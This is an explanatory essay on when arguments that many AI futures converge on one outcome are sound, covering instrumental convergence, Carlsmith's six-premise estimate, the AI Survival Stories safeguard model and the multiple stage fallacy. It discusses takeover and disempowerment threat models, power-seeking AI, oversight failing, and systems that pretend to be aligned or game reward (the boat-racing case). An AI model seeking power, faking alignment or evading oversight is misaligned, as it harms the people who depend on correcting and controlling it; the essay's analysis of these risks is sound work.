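# When do arguments that different AI futures converge on one outcome hold up?

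## What is a convergence argument, and where does the AI debate use one?

A convergence argument is an argument that many different possible futures lead to the same outcome, so that people can predict the outcome without being able to predict how it will come about. An ice cube melting in a warm room is a simple example. A 30-gram cube holds about 10²⁴ water molecules, and nobody can calculate where each of them will go, but it's easy to predict that the cube will be a puddle in a few hours. That will happen even if the cube cracks, slides across the plate or melts faster on the side nearer the radiator.

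A *path* is one possible course of events between now and the outcome, and the *outcome* is the end state that the argument predicts. In the ice example, each of the countless ways the molecules could move is a path, and liquid water is the outcome. The forecast is safe partly because "liquid water" is a coarse description. A forecaster who also tried to predict the shape of the puddle would usually be wrong. A *shared assumption* is a premise that the prediction depends on whichever path events take. Here, the shared assumption is that the ice's surroundings stay above freezing. If somebody puts the plate in a freezer, the prediction fails on every path.

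Detailed forecasts about AI easily go wrong, because a story about the next twenty years includes many uncertain steps. A forecaster with a 70% chance of being right at each of ten steps has less than a 3% chance of getting them all right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accept that this applies to the extinction story in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write in *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the book's online supplement, that the story "isn't a prediction", but they still expect its ending "because many paths lead to the same destination". Yudkowsky had made the point with chess in an older essay collected at Read the Sequences, where he argued that a spectator can predict that Garry Kasparov will win without being able to predict his moves.

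### The concepts behind the AI versions

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use a slightly stricter definition, requiring AI that surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Such a system need not be conscious. As the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence*, the risk arguments depend only on the system being very good at the tasks that help in gaining power.

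A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bales and colleagues imagine an AI system whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It might also seek money, but only to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

A system is *misaligned* if it has goals that its developers did not intend and would not want. This can happen because developers rarely write a modern system's goals by hand. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, they score the system's attempts at a task and adjust it towards whatever scored well. The score may not reflect what the developers wanted. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game and learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Training can also go wrong when the scoring is fine. Another system learned to gather virtual apples, avoid monsters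 and pick up shields for protection, but it kept collecting shields in places that had no monsters.

A misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Showing that a misaligned system would be catastrophic takes a further argument about how far its goals are off and what it would do to achieve them.

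The catastrophe most of these writers have in mind is *disempowerment*, the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Extinction is the extreme case, but people could also live on, even comfortably, with no say in what happens. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known case for concern, which Thorstad sets out, is a series of claims leading to disempowerment. By 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Aligned versions will be much harder to make than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control, which would be an existential catastrophe.

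### Four forms of the argument

Most of Carlsmith's list is an ordinary chain of premises, but convergence comes in at the middle. According to Thorstad, the leading arguments for both the difficulty of alignment and power-seeking appeal to *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the thesis its standard statement in 2012, wrote that such means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The paths here differ in the agent's goal. A system for proving theorems and a system for running a chain of shops would both do better with more money and more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. A forecaster who accepts the thesis therefore does not need to know which goals future systems will have.

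Some philosophers use the same form of reasoning to reach a reassuring conclusion. Bales and colleagues report the suggestion, which they link to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, that as AI systems approach human abilities, their motivations might converge on something like human ones, which would make catastrophic power-seeking rare. The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. Both sides claim that starting goals matter less than one might think, but they disagree about where different starting goals lead.

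In the next form, the futures differ in the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff often point to a feedback loop in which AI systems build smarter AI systems, which build still smarter ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a loop is decently likely, but their argument doesn't depend on it. "Takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome," they write in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the supplement. Their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argues instead that the speed of takeoff "fundamentally shapes" the problem, because many safety methods rely on testing a system, finding faults and fixing them, and a fast takeoff might leave time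 for only one attempt.

Other writers apply the convergence argument to technology as a whole, and say that competition makes the paths converge. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Humanity, they write, "will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses now. They argue that a country that declines to use advanced AI will fall far behind the others, so its refusal will barely change where the world ends up. They predict the automation of virtually all human jobs.

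The three also welcome full automation, which they expect to bring material abundance, medical cures that lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They founded Mechanize, a company that works towards this kind of automation, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. But the claim that full automation will happen is separate from the claim that it will be good, and evidence for one does little to support the other. Bales and colleagues list competition between companies and between governments among the reasons people might deploy dangerous systems, so the same pressure also appears in arguments that AI could lead to disaster. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, dispute that full automation is inevitable. They see an "implicit technological determinism" in the drive to automate everything, and argue that AI could also develop towards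 augmenting workers and making teams of people more capable.

Few people accept or reject convergence arguments wholesale. Seven weeks after their essay on inevitability, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an attack on Yudkowsky and Soares. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that AI systems will pass through many intermediate stages, strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and that people will use those stages to notice and correct problems. The two pieces don't flatly contradict each other, because someone can think that nobody chooses *which* technologies arrive and also that engineers have a good deal of control over how safe they are. But an argument that one outcome is inevitable doesn't by itself show that another is.

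The last form is the claim that the world has an *attractor state*, a state that a system tends to move into from many starting points and then tends to stay in. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl, for example, ends up at the bottom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to such a claim, without using the term, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), which asks whether AI companies are in effect planning to let AI systems take charge. It seems to him that every alternative he knows of is either worse or "severely unstable and would fall apart". If he is right, a world that builds superintelligence can start with any of many arrangements for keeping humans in control and still lose that arrangement.

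Instability alone does not make different futures converge on one outcome. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky also calls the present "unusual and unstable", because economic growth cannot continue at its recent pace for even another 10,000 years. But he concludes that the world should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse, which are very different outcomes. Different paths can also lead to different lasting states. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* describes a period of very fast AI progress that would force "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession", on matters such as new weapons and AI-enabled autocracy. These decisions could produce *lock-in*, where some feature of the world, such as who holds power, becomes nearly permanent. What became locked in would depend on who made the decisions and how.

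### Two other meanings of convergence

People also speak of convergence when experts come to agree. Agreement of this kind doesn't settle whether a convergence argument is sound, since most experts could reject a sound argument or accept a bad one. The agreement is also partial. Bales and colleagues found "little consensus" in 2024 about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but much less agreement that human extinction would follow. Even a single expert can give different estimates. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving 10% over twenty years as a reasonable figure for governments, and saying on another occasion that he actually puts the existential threat above 50%.

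In machine learning, "convergence" also refers to the tendency of separately trained AI models to become alike inside, representing the same things in similar ways. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of this than it looks. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider models that learn to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any model that becomes good at the task will predict blue, grey or black, and none will predict plaid, whatever technology its makers used. Two such models could still do the calculation in quite different ways. Even if they did it identically, that resemblance would not by itself show where the world will end up, though it might be a premise in an argument about the future, for instance if every model shared the same flaw.

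### What the form means for choices

If every path leads to the same outcome, most choices don't affect it. It would not matter much which company built superintelligence first, or how carefully. The choices that matter would be those that lead off all of these paths, just as moving the plate to the freezer keeps the ice from melting.

Whether different futures converge on one outcome can change which policy looks best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 96% if developers are careless and 94% if they are careful. Years of work on being careful would lower the risk by only two percentage points, while a ban that brought it down to 5% would lower it by about ninety. If the figures were instead 40% and 10%, care would lower the risk by thirty points, and a ban, which has drawbacks and might fail, would have to compete with many other measures.

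Real disagreements about policy follow this pattern fairly closely. Bensinger and colleagues call extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, and look to a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" to avert it. The only plan Mowshowitz has that he considers less bad than handing over control is not to build superintelligent AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, in the exchange published with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at something like 1% to 40% and so favours doing many things that each help a bit. The Asterisk review objects to treating takeover stories as interchangeable, arguing that even mildly different stories call for different research and policies.

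People's views on slowing AI down show most clearly whether they think different paths lead to different outcomes. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a proposal for a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, holds that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. Both positions assume that a slow path can end differently from a fast one. Barnett and colleagues, in their essay on automation, argue that delay only postpones an inevitable outcome. Because they think that outcome is good, they consider delay harmful, since some people who might have lived to see the cures will die before they arrive.

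Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the speed of the path to superintelligence changes what happens once someone builds it. But speed still matters to them, and they want action soon because a fast takeoff would leave governments less time to prevent anyone from building it.

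## What must be true for many paths to make one outcome likely?

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about takeoff speed has a simple mathematical form. To use invented numbers, suppose someone builds a superintelligence and the takeoff has a 30% chance of being fast and a 70% chance of being slow. If catastrophe follows 95% of the time in both cases, its overall probability is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.95, and a forecaster doesn't need to know the takeoff speed. But if a slow takeoff led to catastrophe only 40% of the time, the overall probability would fall to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.565, and the forecast would depend heavily on the speed.

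Both sums use the law of total probability:

P(outcome) = sum over all paths of P(path) × P(outcome given path)

For any list of paths of which exactly one will happen, the probability of an outcome is the average of its probabilities on each path, weighted by how likely each path is. This is the law of total probability. To argue for convergence is to argue that this average is high.

### What the formula requires

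Real lists of paths are incomplete. Suppose the listed paths have a combined probability *c*, and the outcome has an average probability *q* across them. The listed paths then contribute *c* × *q* to the outcome's total probability, and unlisted paths contribute between zero and 1 − *c*. If the list covers 60% of what could happen and the outcome is 95% likely across it, the total could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. If the list instead covers 95%, the range narrows to between about 90% and 95%.

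CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. The player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If the die is fair, the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Studying the three visible sides more closely won't narrow that range.

The outcome also has to be likely on every path that has much chance of happening. If it never occurs on a path with a 20% chance, its total probability cannot exceed 80%, even if it is certain on every other path. Improbable exceptions weaken a convergence argument only slightly.

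Finally, the outcome has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Imagine three equally likely paths. The first tends to end in extinction, the second in disempowerment with people still alive, and the third in a world where people matter less to the economy but could still vote to change course. If each path reaches its own ending 90% of the time and never reaches either of the others, a writer could truthfully say there is a 90% chance that humans lose out. But the chance of extinction is only 30%, and the chance of extinction or disempowerment is 60%. A broad outcome is easier to predict, as with the ice cube, but the prediction justifies less. For example, a ban may seem sensible for preventing extinction but excessive for keeping people economically important.

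### Why counting paths is not enough

Under the formula, the number of paths alone does not make an outcome more likely, although somebody who has read fifty stories of AI catastrophe may feel surer of the ending than somebody who has read three. A forecaster can always turn one path into ten by adding details, such as which company builds the system and in which year, but the ten paths only divide the probability the original already had.

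A shared assumption causes a more serious problem. Suppose that every path rests on the same assumption, which has a probability of 0.6, and that the outcome has a probability of 0.95 if the assumption is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the choice of path makes no difference to any of these figures, the probability of the outcome on each path is:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61

With five equally likely paths, the total is still 5 × 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.61, and it would be the same with 500. Strengthening the argument along each path helps little, because even if the outcome were certain whenever the assumption held, the total would reach only 0.64. Evidence about the assumption has much more effect. Raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the total to 0.865, and lowering it to 0.2 reduces the total to 0.27.

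Many catastrophe stories differ in their companies, countries and speeds but assume that developers will be unable to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. A forecast can depend on a single assumption and still be good. The forecast about the ice cube assumes that the room will stay warm, and it is excellent because warm rooms nearly always do. But supporting such a forecast mostly means supporting its assumption, and another story that relies on the same assumption adds almost no support.

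New paths do make the outcome more likely when they depend on a different assumption. Suppose a second assumption is independent of the first and also has a probability of 0.6, and either one is enough to make the outcome 95% likely. The probability that at least one holds is 0.84, so the outcome's probability rises from 0.61 to about 0.81.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI risk by asking how humanity might survive. It starts with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, at least one of these premises must be false.

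In two of their four "survival stories", the first premise is false. In a *technical plateau*, the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In the other two stories, the second premise is false. Under *alignment*, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Under *oversight*, people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

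*AI Survival Stories* uses "destroy" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The term excludes futures in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their private lives. Those futures would count as disempowerment under the definition most writers in this debate use, so the paper's estimates are for a narrower outcome than disempowerment. The estimates also cover a few thousand years, much longer than most forecasts.

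Cappelen and colleagues challenge each story. They point out that AI systems could help improve AI, which would work against a technical plateau, and that even if progress did plateau, millions of human-level systems running the economy and the weapons might be dangerous enough. A ban would need every country to keep to it, even though each would gain by breaking it. Alignment has to overcome conflicts over resources and over humanity's attempts to control AI. Oversight always depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch, and small risks build up over long periods. A 0.1% yearly chance of disaster comes to about 63% over 1,000 years if each year's risk is independent.

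To estimate the probability of destruction, often called "P(doom)", the three treat the stories as layers of protection. They multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through all four. The table shows the results for imaginary people with different views. The figure for each story is its chance of success if the earlier layers have failed.

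| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think their challenges rule out the strong optimist's view, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would still need to be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would succeed to keep the risk down to 5%. But someone only slightly more optimistic than the moderate optimist would put the risk below 5%. Giving each story a 60% chance, for example, makes it 2.6%.

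The table also shows how multiplication magnifies disagreement. The pessimist's figure for destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper attaches this ratio to survival by mistake; their chances of survival differ only about threefold.)

### Safeguards that fail together

If four safeguards each fail half the time and their failures are independent, all four fail together 6.25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they always fail together, that rises to 50%, and three of the four add no protection.

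The method in *AI Survival Stories* can handle both cases, because it multiplies the probabilities of each failure given the earlier ones. If the safeguards always fail together, the probability that all four fail is 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 0.5. The numbers are hard to choose, because someone who thinks each safeguard is "about fifty-fifty" has to reconsider that estimate at every step, given what they would learn about the world from the earlier failures.

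Even imperfect links between the safeguards can make it much more likely that all of them fail. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of the four safeguards fails 80% of the time if it is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. Each safeguard then fails half the time overall, but the probability that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴, or about 21%. That is more than three times what it would be if the safeguards were independent. Once three have failed, control is probably hard, so the fourth has a 79% chance of failing.

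The discussion in *AI Survival Stories* suggests that the challenges to its four stories are related, although the paper describes them as structurally independent. It says that fallible human operators make both alignment and oversight harder, and that systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to monitor. One safeguard can also undermine another. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody pushes for a ban, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

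Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related criticism. People will probably rely on AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Suppose half of the promising oversight methods depend on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, those methods are useless, so oversight's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, and the moderate optimist's 6.25% rises to 9.4%. If a third of the methods need aligned AI and another third amount to a successful ban, the result is 10.4%. The exact figures depend on dividing the probability evenly between types of method, a principle Grossi admits is controversial, so it is clearer that the estimate should rise than by how much.

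Some evidence indicates which technical safeguards share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and AI systems that pretend to be aligned. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train their models: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. These three share almost all of their failure conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if systems generalize from their alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

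Dung and Mai found more variety in other techniques. One trains two AI systems to argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and another alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Their weaknesses differ enough that a combination might cover most of the seven conditions, if engineers can make the two work together. Dung and Mai based all these comparisons on their judgement of the research literature, not on measured failure rates. The comparisons show that a long list of safety techniques may contain far fewer separate safeguards than its length suggests.

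### What the list of survival stories leaves out

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, raises a different objection: the four stories may not include every way to survive. For example, there might be many powerful AI systems, some with goals hostile to humanity and beyond anyone's control, but none able to seize power because the others would stop it. This future fits none of the four stories, because AI has not reached a plateau, the systems are not all aligned, and humans are not overseeing them. Since the method counts every future outside the four stories as destruction, leaving out ways to survive makes its estimate too high. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound.

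Adding a fifth story called "anything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of possibilities they haven't thought of. Grossi shows that the answer becomes unstable. Giving the catch-all a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's figure to about 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the figure drops to 0.39%.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and that a world of many competing AI systems counts as a fifth survival story. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party, where someone who lists illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter will seldom be surprised by another reason. The analogy assumes that we can list the ways of surviving AI about as completely, which is the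 point in dispute. We can list why guests miss parties because we have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside extremely powerful AI.

Calling the estimate an "upper bound" is also too strong. Leaving out survival stories raises it, but underrating the links between safeguards lowers it, and the second error may be larger.

Other critics question the probabilities or the definition of the outcome. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that conflict between the goals of AI systems and humans would not necessarily lead to destruction, since nation-states also have conflicting goals and don't usually try to wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states hold back partly because their rivals can hurt them, and humanity might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They add that they meant only to lower the estimated probability that alignment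 succeeds, not to prove that it will fail. That is enough to support their claim of a significant risk, but a convergence argument for catastrophe has to show that alignment would probably fail on nearly every path.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that people might survive indefinitely with very low welfare. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the definition of destruction leaves this future out, but they doubt it is likely. They suggest that if competition for resources led AI systems to push people down to subsistence, the same competition would probably push people below subsistence.

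### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), summarized earlier, sets out six premises that must all be true for catastrophe to occur. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
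| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. With low and high values for the premises, the 2021 estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A reader who now treats the first premise as certain and keeps the other probabilities the same gets 7.9%.

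Some of the steps cover several different futures. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that alignment could be hard enough that some powerful systems are misaligned, while careful developers also have aligned ones that might help prevent a takeover. A single probability for the fifth step has to average over worlds with and without these aligned systems. The law of total probability therefore applies to individual steps as well as to the whole argument.

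Carlsmith multiplies several numbers to estimate the probability of catastrophe, as do Cappelen and colleagues in *AI Survival Stories*, but leaving out possibilities skews the two estimates in opposite directions. Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes that follow all six of his steps. It leaves out, for example, one that begins when somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Unlisted catastrophes make his estimate too low, while unlisted ways to survive make the estimate in *AI Survival Stories* too high. Dung therefore recommends using both methods. If Carlsmith's supposed lower bound is higher than the supposed upper bound from *AI Survival Stories*, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

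### Many ways to fail, or many steps needed

Writers can often describe the same situation either as alternatives, any one of which is enough (a *disjunctive* argument), or as requirements that must all be met (a *conjunctive* argument). For example, "humanity survives if any of four safeguards works" means the same as "humanity is destroyed only if all four fail". The probability of survival is the same under either description, though the first makes survival sound easy and the second makes destruction sound hard.

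Whether any one condition is enough or all are needed is sometimes an empirical question. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) maps the events that could lead to disaster in a branching diagram. It includes four measures for making an AI system's goals safe, and it leaves open whether developers would need all of them or only some. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of working and any one is enough, goal safety fails 6.25% of the time. If all four are necessary, it fails 93.75% of the time. Listing the four measures therefore doesn't show how likely failure is unless the writer also says how many are needed.

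Breaking a claim into required steps can make it look too unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how, in August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance at most about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. The low initial forecast may have been reasonable, but Silver was wrong to keep the later stages at 50%, because a candidate who had passed the first four would be much stronger than he had supposed.

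Arbital lists other ways to go wrong. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so each added stage lowers the product. They also treat stages as necessary when the outcome can happen without them, and sceptics have a motive to add more stages. The page quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology".

That goes too far. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that Yudkowsky has only two examples, one of them a post of Kaufman's own. He adds that businesses routinely use the method to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, and that it works much better there than guessing the final rate directly. But businesses can check each step against past customers, and there is no such record for human disempowerment. The example is therefore better evidence for splitting a problem into steps than for trusting the estimate for each step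 in this case.

Carlsmith anticipated much of this criticism, and warned that readers may fail to imagine what would follow if the earlier premises were true. As a partial check, he restates the argument in an appendix with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits the check is weak, because he had already grown used to thinking in six steps. Using fewer steps can also mislead, by hiding how many things a prediction requires.

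The charge can also apply to pessimists. In the fictional dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the pessimist Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change once AI is too powerful for people to correct, and that developers won't solve every resulting problem on the first try. Simplicia asks whether this is the same mistake in reverse. If 24 solutions each have an independent 90% chance of working, they all work only about 8% of the time. But if one good method solves most of the problems together, the chance could be close to 90%. Doomimir's conclusion therefore depends on how separate the problems are, which can't be inferred from their number.

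Lists of ways to fail can mislead even when nobody multiplies probabilities. Suppose a writer names ten routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance. Adding the chances suggests that catastrophe is certain. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%, and if a single event decides whether all ten occur, it is 10%. Small overestimates of each route's chance also add up as the list grows. Writers often say only that things can go wrong in many ways, without giving a total, so readers can't tell which of these figures they have in mind.

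### Conditions for a convergence argument

A claim that many paths make one outcome likely should meet these conditions:

- The listed paths cover most of what could happen, or there is a separate reason to expect the same outcome on the paths left out.
- The outcome is likely on every path that has a substantial chance of happening. An attractor state would be one possible reason.
- The outcome has one definition and one time limit throughout.
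- The argument states its shared assumptions and supports them directly, since extra paths cannot make up for a doubtful one.
- The estimate for each step or safeguard takes account of what earlier successes or failures would reveal.
- The argument makes clear whether each item on a list is sufficient by itself or only one of several requirements.

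## Can an endpoint be easier to predict than the way there?

Yudkowsky and Soares divide questions about the future into easy calls and hard calls. One easy call, from a passage in their book's introduction that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is that a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even though nobody knows which numbers the buyer will pick or which will come up. Dates are usually hard calls. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online resources, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first test was six years away. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. They count human extinction by superhuman AI as an easy call too.

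Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found about a dozen uses. One of these predictions had already failed, since anyone in 1972 would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose plane broke up in mid-air, would die, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a reason for hope. Quirk objects that the comparisons with physics imply the certainty of a natural law, and that the argument about AI doesn't justify that certainty.

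The extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't provide that certainty either. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they offer several options at some points in the plot to illustrate that none of them leads anywhere good. But they chose the options and decided where each one led.

### What makes the familiar cases safe

An endpoint can be easier to predict than the way there if differences between paths shrink over time. Suppose a quantity changes once a year, and each new value is half the old one plus 5. If it starts somewhere between 0 and 100, it could be anywhere between 5 and 55 after one year, but after ten years it will be within 0.1 of 10. If the quantity doubled every year instead, an uncertainty of 1 at the start would grow to 1,024 after ten years. So a forecaster who claims to know an endpoint needs some reason to think that differences between paths will shrink.

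The winner of a chess game can be easier to predict than the moves because players have a record of results. Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat almost any human opponent, though the opponent can't predict its moves. Chess has two players with opposite aims and an agreed definition of winning, and the Elo rating system turns past results into forecasts. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point, so a lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99.

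By a known law of chemistry, a closed mixture at a fixed temperature and pressure tends towards the composition with the lowest Gibbs free energy, whatever short-lived compounds form along the way. Chemists can calculate that composition, but they can't use the law to work out how long the mixture will take to reach it. For example, graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

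It is easier to predict that a radioactive atom will eventually decay than to predict when. An atom with a measured half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, but its chance of lasting an hour is (1/2)⁶⁰, or less than one in a quintillion. The eventual decay is predictable because the rate stays the same and the decay is permanent. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were 2% each year, an invented figure, the chance of one within a century would be 87%. But people can change that rate. If they halved the yearly risk every decade, the total would be about 33%.

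The most common analogy is climate forecasting. Scientists can make useful predictions about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now, because they are predicting an average, which smooths out the chaos of daily weather. That average depends on the greenhouse gases in the air, and the amount of gas depends on what people emit in the meantime, so scientists publish different temperatures for different emissions paths. Climate forecasting shows that a distant average can be predictable, but it's a poor example of an endpoint that stays the same whatever people do.

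### Barnett's objections

Matthew Barnett, later a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made several of these points against MIRI in 2024. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% without a global pause. He argued that the steps toward an endpoint are usually easier to predict than the endpoint itself, so a claim that the reverse is true needs a good reason. The climate comparison doesn't provide one, because it contrasts an average with a single value. The climate of 2040 is not generally harder to predict than the climate of 2100.

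Barnett accepted that chemists have such a reason. But he had seen no compelling argument that advanced AI leads to an equilibrium that depends very little on how people develop it. Even if somebody found such an argument, they would still have to show that everyone is dead in that equilibrium.

He thought the chess analogy assumed too much. It treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as the other, and makes one side's gain the other's loss. It also assumes that the systems want to win. And "winning" could mean that AI systems end up with more resources than people or that they kill everybody, which are very different outcomes.

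The analogy supports part of the case. If a superintelligence were in direct conflict with humanity, it would be reasonable to bet on the far more capable side without knowing its plan. Quirk accepts this, but is less persuaded that a superintelligence would certainly choose to defeat humanity or refuse to serve its creators. A Lawfare review also finds the book's central thesis unproven. The questions it considers open include how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The second question is about the path, so the reviewer evidently doesn't think the path can be ignored.

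### Flight and the birds

Human flight is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that flying machines were possible, centuries before anyone built one that worked and without knowing what it would look like. Early designers copied birds' flapping wings, but flapping turned out to be unnecessary. Human brains likewise show that intelligence is physically possible, and there is no obvious reason to think greater intelligence is impossible.

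The timing of flight was much harder to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that a 1903 *New York Times* article suggested a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and that the Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Forecasts of when AI will arrive have also changed quickly. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* resources report that in 2021 the community on Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected the first truly general AI in 2049, and that in 2023 it expected it in 2033.

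Barnett did not dispute that superintelligence is possible and that somebody will eventually build it, but he denied that this justifies an 80% chance of extinction. Leonardo could learn from watching birds that flight was possible, but not whether aircraft would mostly carry passengers or bombs.

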